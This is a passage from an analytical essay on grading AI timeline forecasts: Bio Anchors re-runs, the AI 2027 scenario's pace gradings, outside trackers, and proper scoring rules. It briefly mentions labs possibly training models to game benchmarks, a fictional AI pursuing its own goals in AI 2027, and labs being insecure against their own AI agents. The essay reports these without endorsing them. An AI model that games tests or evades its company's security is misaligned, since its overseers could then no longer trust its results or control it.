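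Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, handles this input better. Its baseline comes from a 2022 study of computer vision that found a gain of 2.5 times a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.8 to 6. A separate input covers how well progress in vision carries over to transformative AI. Cotra also had doubts about how well progress would carry over, but she combined them with the measurement in one number. Both her 1.3 and the unadjusted 1.7 are below that interval.

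Collecting more forecasts does not replace measuring the inputs. Using estimates from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament for several of the inputs to Cotra's model moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090. The participants expected much less spending on training than Cotra did. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 at an estimated cost of $50 million, which was already more than they had predicted for 2024.

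### How well anyone knows the measured rate

The figure of 3 for algorithmic progress comes mainly from one study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

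Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale and estimates faster progress than earlier work, though its results are broadly consistent with that work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how the results for different capability levels are combined. It forecasts about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

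Some of the difference comes from what the studies count. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The MIRI analysis also includes the later stages, in which companies train models to reason at length. These models often use more compute to answer each question, so some of the compute apparently saved in training may have moved to answering questions. Companies may also have trained newer models to do well on the tests.

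Both studies measure the resources a later model needs to match an earlier one. Matching an earlier model may be easier than advancing the frontier, because a company that is catching up already knows which methods worked and can train on the outputs of stronger models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. This matters for a forecast because data and algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate, and AI that speeds up the search for algorithms may do less for the supply of data.

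The next table repeats the rough calculation for Bio Anchors with different rates of algorithmic progress after 2023. Physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year throughout.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 2034 |
| 3 times | 2032 |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the 2024 interval) | 2030 |
| 16 times (lower MIRI figure) | 2028 |
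| 60 times (higher MIRI figure) | 2027 |

The dates span seven years, even though everyone in the table would claim to be using a measured input. The growth rate of effective compute as a whole is somewhat less controversial, and Forethought also uses a figure of roughly 10 times a year. But that figure would be far too low if the MIRI rates applied at the frontier.

### A match with current opinion

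The climate study used temperature records as the outcome, O, but there is no outcome yet for AGI. A re-run can therefore give P′ − P, the effect of correcting the inputs, but not O − P′, the error that remains afterward. Even with correct inputs, errors in the equations could still make the prediction wrong by decades.

Alexander takes it as a good sign that the corrected model gives 2030, because this matches what people in the field now expect. But the expectations he describes range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so late 2028, late 2034 and Davidson's original 2043 would also have matched, and the test could hardly have failed. When a reader asked how he could already call Davidson's date wrong, Alexander agreed that it was a judgment call. He called it wrong because it depended on an input now known to be wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't show when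 AGI will arrive.

These models have also influenced current opinion. Kokotajlo has said that Cotra's report was one of the main reasons his forecast moved from around 2050 to around 2030. He replaced the inputs he disagreed with in her model and got a date near 2030. If such forecasts now agree with a corrected version of the same model, they add little evidence that its equations are right.

He considered the training requirement the most important input. In his view, changing only that to a reasonable value, while keeping Cotra's slow algorithmic progress, gives a median of around 2030. So either correcting the growth rates or lowering the training requirement can produce a date near 2030. Measurements support correcting the growth rates, but they can't show whether the requirement should also be lowered. Making both changes would give a still earlier date.

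### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that better inputs couldn't fix Bio Anchors. He didn't think facts about brains or evolution show how much compute AGI needs. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, he thought researchers would find a faster one before then.

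Alexander replies that no such new approach has appeared. Progress has come mostly from more compute and has stayed fairly predictable, as Cotra assumed. He credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI before 2050, but thinks existing methods are approaching it sooner than either of them expected.

Yudkowsky's defenders point to the reasoning models of 2024, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they respond. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. The defenders argue that Yudkowsky had predicted exactly this size of change. Others respond that the change brought perhaps two years of progress at little cost and can't be repeated for long, because extra computing time for each answer soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Alexander considers the change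 real but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics also dispute the anchors themselves. Most of the compute in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Alexander's critics argue that even if the extreme anchors cancel out, the method gives no reason to trust the less extreme ones, because it also produced an estimate like this.

Some suspect that Cotra's conclusion owed more to what sounded respectable in 2020 than to the evidence. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little freedom to choose a convenient value. But in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 by making about five other changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She could have made such changes in 2020, so the model left room for judgment, though this doesn't show that she used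 it to reach a respectable date.

The re-runs support Cotra's approach to growth. Effective compute was useful to extrapolate, and her main error was in a rate that others could later measure. The re-runs don't resolve Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors, because no measurement has confirmed the training requirement. Crox reached late 2028 only after replacing Davidson's requirement, which came from Cotra's method, with one based on what AI systems could already do.

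## Grading the AI 2027 scenario against events

Re-running Bio Anchors with measured inputs changes its predicted date for AGI, but nobody can compare the new date with an outcome yet. Readers can check a detailed scenario sooner because it also describes the years before the outcome. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes events period by period from mid-2025 and gives numbers for benchmark scores, computing power, company revenue and much else. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

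Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have graded it twice. In February 2026 they put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

### Turning a story into dated claims

To grade a scenario, someone has to extract the claims that events could contradict, date each one, and choose a measurement to test it. Some claims in AI 2027 need almost no work, such as the leading AI company reaching $18 billion in annualised revenue by late 2025, but others leave the grader with decisions to make.

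According to the AI 2027 scenario, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the leading company's new data centres will allow a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, "a thousand times more than GPT-4". But 10²⁸ is 500 times 2 × 10²⁵, so a grader has to choose between a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP and one of a thousand times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

An early independent check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), took "mid-2025" to mean August. Readers then disagreed about whether a result from 29 September was a month or a month and a half late.

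A prediction's grade can depend on the source used to check it. The scenario has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. A reader commenting on a Second Thoughts article pointed out that OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, about 15% below the prediction. On secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies, the figure was slightly above $1 trillion, in line with the prediction.

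Tests can also change after a prediction is made. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025, up from the 38% that OpenAI's Operator had scored. The test's makers then released a corrected version on which Operator fell to 31% while Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36%, so a single factor can't convert scores between the two versions. *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the versions as equivalent because skilled humans score about 70% on both. If they are equivalent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within about three points of the target in late September, and an agent that used GPT-5 with ten attempts passed it a few days later.

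### How the pace multiplier works

Lifland and Kokotajlo convert each result into a pace multiplier. Their calculations are in a spreadsheet, and the formula below is a reconstruction from the figures in their posts:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

Both times run from April 2025, when the scenario came out. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they take twice as long as predicted.

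OpenAI's valuation is a check on the formula. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six to seven months after publication. The formula therefore gives a pace between 0.28 and 0.5, depending on the exact dates, and the graders' figure was 0.44.

**SWE-bench Verified** is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. AI systems write the fixes, and automated tests check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo give a starting score of 72%, a prediction of 85% by mid-2025, and an actual best of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore rose 2.5 points, compared with a predicted 13. If the predicted score rises in a straight line, it gains 2.5 points in 2.5/13 of the period. The actual gain took the whole period, so progress was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted.

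The pace is sensitive to small changes in the final score, because the predicted rise was only 13 points. Two more points would have raised the pace from 0.19 to 0.35. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* also disagreed about which scores to use. A system can raise its score by making many attempts at each problem in parallel and submitting the most promising one, but this takes more computing. The best score on the public leaderboard when the scenario came out was lower than 72%.

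| Starting score | Score in August 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (the graders' figure) | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 65.4% (public leaderboard) | 74.5% | 0.46 |
| 70.3% (parallel attempts) | 80% (parallel attempts) | 0.66 |

The two scores in the last row are at least comparable, since both allow parallel attempts. One commenter objected that nobody knew how many attempts the companies had used, and that the scenario's authors probably hadn't based their forecast on such scores.

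The measured pace of progress also depends on the date of the check. Scores jump when companies release new models, and progress looks slower just before a release than just after it. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, so the systems released after Opus 4.1 covered half of the predicted 13 points.

The benchmark also had faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the set, so a system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, just short of the prediction.

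### The February 2026 grading

The first grading covered events up to the end of 2025 and 15 numerical predictions. The table combines figures from Lifland and Kokotajlo with details they gave later in replies to Second Thoughts.

| Prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, against 85% predicted | about 0.19 (reconstructed) |
| 80% time horizon | depends on which predicted curve counts | 1.04 or 0.66 |
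| Revenue of the leading company | about $20 billion, against $18 billion | about 1.16 (inferred) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in October instead of June | 0.44 |
| Uplift in AI software research | behind | 0.17 |
| Compute | mostly on pace | close to 1 |

The revenue figure is calculated from Lifland's statement that revenue and valuation averaged 0.80 and from the valuation figure of 0.44. Within compute, the possible exception was the largest training run. The graders' best guess was that no company had clearly exceeded the training run for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies publish so little about training.

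Second Thoughts took the lowest number, 0.17 for uplift, to mean that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Lifland replied that the pace was 17% slower than predicted, which would make the multiplier 0.83. Kokotajlo said that the authors had overestimated uplift at the start, and that it had since risen from a lower level about as steeply as they expected. His explanation fits 0.17 better than 0.83, and so does the August post, which describes the pace for uplift as much lower than the others.

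Some invented numbers show how this produces such a low pace. Suppose AI 2027 predicted that uplift would rise from 1.15 to 1.35 during 2025, and its authors now think it rose from 1.00 to 1.18. Measured from 1.15, uplift gained 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 0.15. The actual gain was 0.18, or 90% of the prediction. The low pace correctly reflects that AI was helping less than the authors had thought, but it is a poor guide to how fast uplift will grow.

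The headline figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. It comes from grouping them into categories and averaging the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Averaging the predictions individually gives higher results because seven of the 15 concerned compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. If those seven had averaged exactly 1, the other eight would have averaged 0.53. Cutting the weight on compute from seven fifteenths to a quarter would then lower the overall mean from 0.75 to 0.65.

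Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group predictions by category because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and they can track capability directly. Grouping also makes statistical sense because predictions about the same data centres tend to be right or wrong together. If each pair of the seven predictions had a correlation of 0.8, they would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent predictions. But grouping also gives a lot of weight to small categories such as uplift, which is both an outlier and partly a guess.

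### Two curves for the time horizon

The graders calculated that METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of one predicted curve and 0.66 times the pace of another. The 1.04 figure uses a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, taken from the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. The 0.66 figure uses the curve on the graph that the AI Futures Project originally shared. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that this graph contained an error. They show both curves together in their post but don't explain the error.

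If actual and predicted progress are both counted from April 2025, nine months had passed by the end of the year. A pace of 0.66 means that the measured horizon had by then reached the level that the mistaken curve predicted after six months. The model's trajectory predicted the same level after a little over nine months.

The model didn't generate the scenario, so several curves could represent it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team did much of the work on timelines late in the project, when moving the scenario's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecasts influenced the order and spacing of some milestones, but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

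The 1.04 is the fairer comparison for testing whether AI is moving as fast as the model requires for a superhuman coder in March 2027, because a faulty graph doesn't affect that question. The 0.66 matters more for judging the authors as forecasters, because readers saw that curve before the results came in. Forecasters who pick out a trajectory later, even from an old model, have some freedom to choose one that fits. Lifland and Kokotajlo published both numbers and added that their newer model would have given a pace between the two if they had used it in April 2025.

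The choice of curve will matter more in later gradings. The old model's central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. A trajectory that the forecasters built by hand in the newer model, also at the scenario's speed, reaches about a working year by then, which is roughly 17 times as long, or four doublings more. A measured horizon of one month would put AI ahead of the old model's curve but more than three doublings behind the newer model's.

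### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures to include and how to average them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his central figure. The set of predictions had changed:

- The graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025, because they were old.
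- They left out the compute budget of the largest Chinese AI company because they had too little data.
- They split uplift in two, with one estimate for the AI that companies sell and one for the AI they use internally. In February they had compared a single estimate with both predictions.

Dropping SWE-bench removed one of the lowest scores, which would raise the average, but dropping the old compute predictions removed several that were mostly on pace, which would lower it. So the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show how much AI progress sped up. If the two grades were comparable, a pace of 65% over the first nine months and 75% over all 16 would imply a pace of nearly 90% since the start of 2026. Measuring the change would require applying the August method to the February predictions.

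The graders' largest numerical error was on public salience, the amount of attention the public pays to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they thought AI had clearly become more prominent. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. That may be right, but forecasters who could replace any measure that contradicted their impression would rarely record a miss. A better reason for leaving salience out of the pace is that public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves.

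**Claims without numbers.** The graders found the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They called the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In that section, China's government starts taking AI seriously, merges the country's AI projects into one centralised effort and prioritises getting chips. The graders had seen no sign of this and concluded that it probably hadn't happened.

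Other details about China held up better. The scenario has the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and an analysis using the Epoch Capabilities Index put the gap at about seven months. The graders still thought the scenario's 12% was a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's AI compute, although they didn't have a good estimate of the real share.

In the scenario, the leading company's security also reaches a level that protects it against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The graders thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached this level, because they weren't secure against their own AI agents. The companies might rate higher if the standard covered only theft of their models.

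By early October 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no further grading on its blog.

### What outside assessors found

Authors who grade their own forecast have an interest in the result and make many of the choices that determine it. Here, two of those choices counted against their forecast. They took their February headline from the category averages, which were lower than the averages of individual predictions, and they kept their original estimate of starting uplift, which was too high. Most other assessors have graded the forecast more favorably.

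*Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as weeks behind, not months. It based this on the more generous SWE-bench scores and the replacement version of OSWorld. Commenters replied that a one-month delay in a forecast covering only four or five months is a slowdown of 20% or more.

The most systematic outside check is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors. It sorts 53 predictions by status:

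| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 predictions, which is 51% of all 53, 61% of those that are testable, and 87% of those with a clear verdict. The success rate therefore depends more on how the large "emerging" group is counted than on the four clear failures. AI agents collect the evidence for the tracker, and its author approves each change of status and calibrates against the AI Futures Project's own grading where possible. The tracker therefore isn't a fully independent check on that grading.

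The tracker's main finding is that risks have arrived earlier than AI 2027 predicted, while most capability predictions are behind schedule. Its chief example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in software without being trained specifically to do so. The tracker matches this ability to Agent-2, a fictional AI of early 2027, and concludes that the ability arrived about a year early.

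FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches the same event to a passage about Agent-1, an earlier fictional AI that becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. That passage is set in late 2025, so on this reading the real event in April 2026 came a few months late. Both matches are reasonable. The scenario is long, so a grader who starts from a striking event and looks for a similar passage will often find one.

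FutureSearch is only partly an outsider, since its forecasters contributed to the original timelines forecast. They were the most conservative group, with a date of 2032 for the superhuman coder. In its update, FutureSearch calls the parallels with recent events unnerving, especially the conflict between the US government and Anthropic. In the scenario, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused certain terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel, but a strict grader could call it a miss, because the government acted against a company, whereas in the scenario a company acts against its own staff. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right or how close they came.

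### Easy, vague and unlikely claims

Vague wording creates a similar problem in the authors' own gradings. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently". The graders counted this as correct because several OpenAI models were probably continuations of the same base model. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had imagined daily or weekly retraining and would have given a B. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario places continual learning in early 2027. His reply explains what the authors meant but doesn't specify how often "frequently" is.

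Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help with bioweapons was on track. The graders had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their official risk levels. But Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing stricter protection, and OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach the higher level. These were precautions, and much of the research behind them concerned help for beginners.

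A third reader asked how claims about Agent-1 could be mostly right when the forecasters' graph gave it a time horizon between one working week and one month, and no real AI had one that long. The objection is serious because the qualitative grading is based on whether something resembling each sentence has happened, so it can give credit for the description of an AI even when no AI that capable exists yet.

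Some of the scenario's sentences were already true when it came out. Lifland and Kokotajlo said so about a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification, and called it an easy prediction. A commenter on their grading observed that nobody can grade claims about whether an AI is truly aligned until something goes badly wrong.

To judge whether a correct prediction was impressive, a grader needs to know what other people expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that asked forecasters about the same year. The respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. The scenario's forecast for the benchmark was also too optimistic. Its revenue forecast for one company was only about 10% too low, whereas the respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by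 a factor of about two, though the two revenue questions weren't identical.

AI 2027 depicts events moving faster than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was about a year later than the scenario. If that extra year were spread evenly, his median would imply 1.75/2.75, or 0.64, of the scenario's pace, which is almost exactly the headline result of the February grading.

Scenarios tend to be too fast even when the estimate for every step is good. Suppose a scenario has five successive steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking six. Using the most likely duration for each step gives a total of ten months. But the chance that all five steps are quick is only 8%, and the median total is 18 months, so events would typically move at 0.56 times the scenario's pace.

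Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this point with the scenario's authors. One author replied that they had guessed what was most likely at each step while also trying to keep the whole story plausible. Lifland told AXRP that always choosing the most likely event would also leave out too many surprises. He said that some details, such as the AI's goals, had to be specific and were therefore unlikely, and he gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

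### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the next five years of AI, year by year. At the time, the best language models could add single-digit numbers correctly only a little more than half the time. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, reviewed the earlier scenario's record when he introduced the new one on Astral Codex Ten. He thought that someone who didn't know when Kokotajlo wrote it could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of those years.

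Alexander listed three errors:

| Event | Kokotajlo's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on chip exports to China | mid-2024 | late 2022 |
| AI beats humans at the board game Diplomacy | 2025 | late 2022 |
| Rise in AI-generated propaganda | during the period | did not materialise |

Both dated events came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, at two to three times the forecast pace counting from mid-2021. AI 2027 has erred mostly in the other direction, so the two scenarios don't show a consistent bias that readers could correct for. Kokotajlo has since confirmed, in his exchange with Second Thoughts, that AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared.

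This record makes Kokotajlo's forecasts more credible than those of someone with no record, but probably by less than Alexander's enthusiasm suggests. Alexander gave examples rather than a count of all the claims, and his review appeared before the part of the scenario covering mid-2025 to 2026 could be graded. There is also a selection effect, since many people speculated about AI in 2021 and readers remember this scenario because it turned out to be fairly accurate. A better test would cover every AI scenario from that year, including the forgotten ones.

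### From a slower pace to a later takeoff

The authors use the pace to estimate when the rest of the scenario might happen. The AI Futures Project gives the calculation for the arrival of the Automated Coder, which in the scenario falls at the start of 2027:

new date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

At a pace of 0.75, this gives 2027.58, or about August 2027. The next table applies the formula to several of the published grades and also gives the date of superintelligence, which the scenario places at the end of 2027.

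| Pace | Source of the figure | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | lowest February average | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | central figure in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

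The choice between category and individual averages in February therefore moves the Automated Coder date by at most 11 months, which is small compared with the decades of uncertainty in some of the authors' own forecasts.

The formula extrapolates the average pace so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that this pace would continue, because they expected the growth of training compute and of the human workforce to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for the slowdown, the projected takeoff moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment delays the start by more than half a year, about as much as the choice of average does.

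The formula also lengthens the takeoff itself, from one year in the scenario to about a year and a half at a pace of 0.65. But the length of a takeoff depends mainly on how strongly AI speeds up its own development once it automates research, and SWE-bench scores and valuations from 2025 are weak evidence of that. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* found most of the story up to the end of 2026 unsurprising, and expected reality to diverge from it only when Agent-2 almost fully automates AI research. Another commenter, replying to Second Thoughts, described AI 2027 as two stories, a fairly normal one until early 2027 followed by a sudden leap.

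When believers and sceptics expect nearly the same events, those events can't do much to settle their disagreement. If someone who expects a takeoff in 2027 gives a prediction an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 70%, then the prediction coming true multiplies the odds of a 2027 takeoff by only 1.14. Lifland thinks better evidence will appear before strong AGI, but that people will need to look for it carefully.

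The formula also takes its end point from the scenario. If another forecaster had published the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 in a story where the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2035, the same measurements would give the same pace of 0.75, and the formula would put the Automated Coder in spring 2038. Readers can use the grades to check whether events are following the early chapters, but the time between those chapters and the takeoff still comes from the forecaster's model or judgment. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* wished for a slower scenario like this, with predictions for the same benchmarks, as a comparison.

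Kokotajlo gave the pace method little weight in August, moving his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it. In February, he and Lifland had expected that even the evidence at the end of 2026 would probably not be enough for anyone to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

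## Scoring probability forecasts about AI

The pace multiplier applies to a single predicted scenario. Most forecasters assign probabilities to many possible outcomes, so a grader has to score those probabilities. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a 10% chance to an Automated Coder by January 2027. Whatever happens by then can't prove the 10% right or wrong. A scoring rule converts the probability and the outcome into a penalty, and the average penalty over many forecasts shows who forecasts well.

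### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0 on both, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.693 on the log score.

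Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from a survey that AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models. OpenAI did so in three areas, and the table shows the score for the median probability in each.

| Risk area | Median probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.160 | 0.511 |
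| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.490 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.123 | 0.431 |
| Average | | 0.258 | 0.715 |

The medians did slightly worse than a coin flip on both scores, mainly because of the 30% forecast. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and reports p has an expected Brier score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 0.6. The absolute difference between p and o isn't a proper rule. Under it, the same forecaster would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

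The Brier and log scores differ most on events that a forecaster considered very unlikely. If such an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% have almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% has an infinite log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

Some organisations rescale these scores for readers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, uses a Brier Index that puts coin-flip guessing at 50% and perfect foresight at 100%. The rescaling doesn't change anyone's ranking, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out.

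For a quantity such as a benchmark score or a date, the forecaster gives a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is x or less, and let y be the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This amounts to computing a Brier score for every possible threshold x and adding them all up. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the distance between that number and the outcome. The table shows three forecasts centred on 88% for SWE-bench Verified when the result is 81%.

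| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Exactly 88% | 7.0 points |
| Spread evenly from 86% to 90% | 6.3 points |
| Spread evenly from 78% to 98% | 4.1 points |

The widest forecast scored best because it gave some probability to results near 81%. If the result had been 88%, the widest forecast would have scored 1.7 and the narrower one would have scored 0.3.

### Points, dollars and years

A CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so it makes little sense to average a two-point error on a benchmark with a two-year error in a date. Converting one into the other doesn't help much, because the conversion depends on how fast the benchmark score is rising. Two points are less than three weeks of progress at 40 points a year, but almost five months at five points a year.

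An extreme case is the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, in which a panel of experts forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median forecast was therefore at least 19 points too low for 2026 and about five years too late for reaching 33%. A commenter noted that 33% was five problems out of 15, so each problem was worth almost seven points, or well over a year of progress at the pace the experts expected.

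Even errors in the same unit may not be comparable. One remedy is to divide each error by the error of a forecast of no change. The next table shows this ratio for the other questions in the AI Digest survey, which 421 people took.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
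| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.27 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

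The median forecast missed OSWorld by nearly twice as many points as SWE-bench, but the relative errors are about equal because OSWorld scores rose much further. Relative error is sensitive to the starting value, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. With that score as the starting value, the relative error for SWE-bench is 0.77.

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one large underestimate. The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. Forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it.

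An outdated starting figure explains only part of the error in the revenue forecasts. AI Digest gave respondents a figure from August 2024, and the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. Respondents would have forecast public concern much more accurately by predicting no change.

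Forecasters often count their errors on METR's time horizon in doublings, but a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Likewise, their 80% intervals should contain the result 80% of the time. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 80% intervals, and about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result. The share ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench.

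This looks like good calibration, but the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes. If AI companies had earned $20 billion instead of $30.4 billion, many more of the revenue intervals would probably have contained the result, and the same forecasts would have looked better calibrated.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the other five, of which one happens. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores a better 0.16, because the forecasts better separate the events that happen from those that don't.

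Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, took the survey in December 2024 and later reviewed her answers in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She could still come third because a rank only compares a forecaster with the other entrants.

She set herself a calibration test for 2026. She listed five tasks she thought AI would probably learn to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five she thought it probably still couldn't do, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% sure of each prediction, so she expected to get eight of the ten right.

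Ten predictions are a weak test of calibration. Even if they were independent, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would have a 30% chance of getting exactly eight right, and one who is right only 60% of the time would have a 12% chance. If the forecasts were made with 80% confidence, getting eight right would favour good calibration over that degree of overconfidence by a factor of 2.5.

### Scoring a date before the event

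On 31 December every benchmark has a score, but AGI may not have a date. A grader can't say how many years off a forecast is until the event happens. But the forecaster also gave a probability that it would have happened by now, and that part is ready to score. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by time t, and nothing has arrived, then

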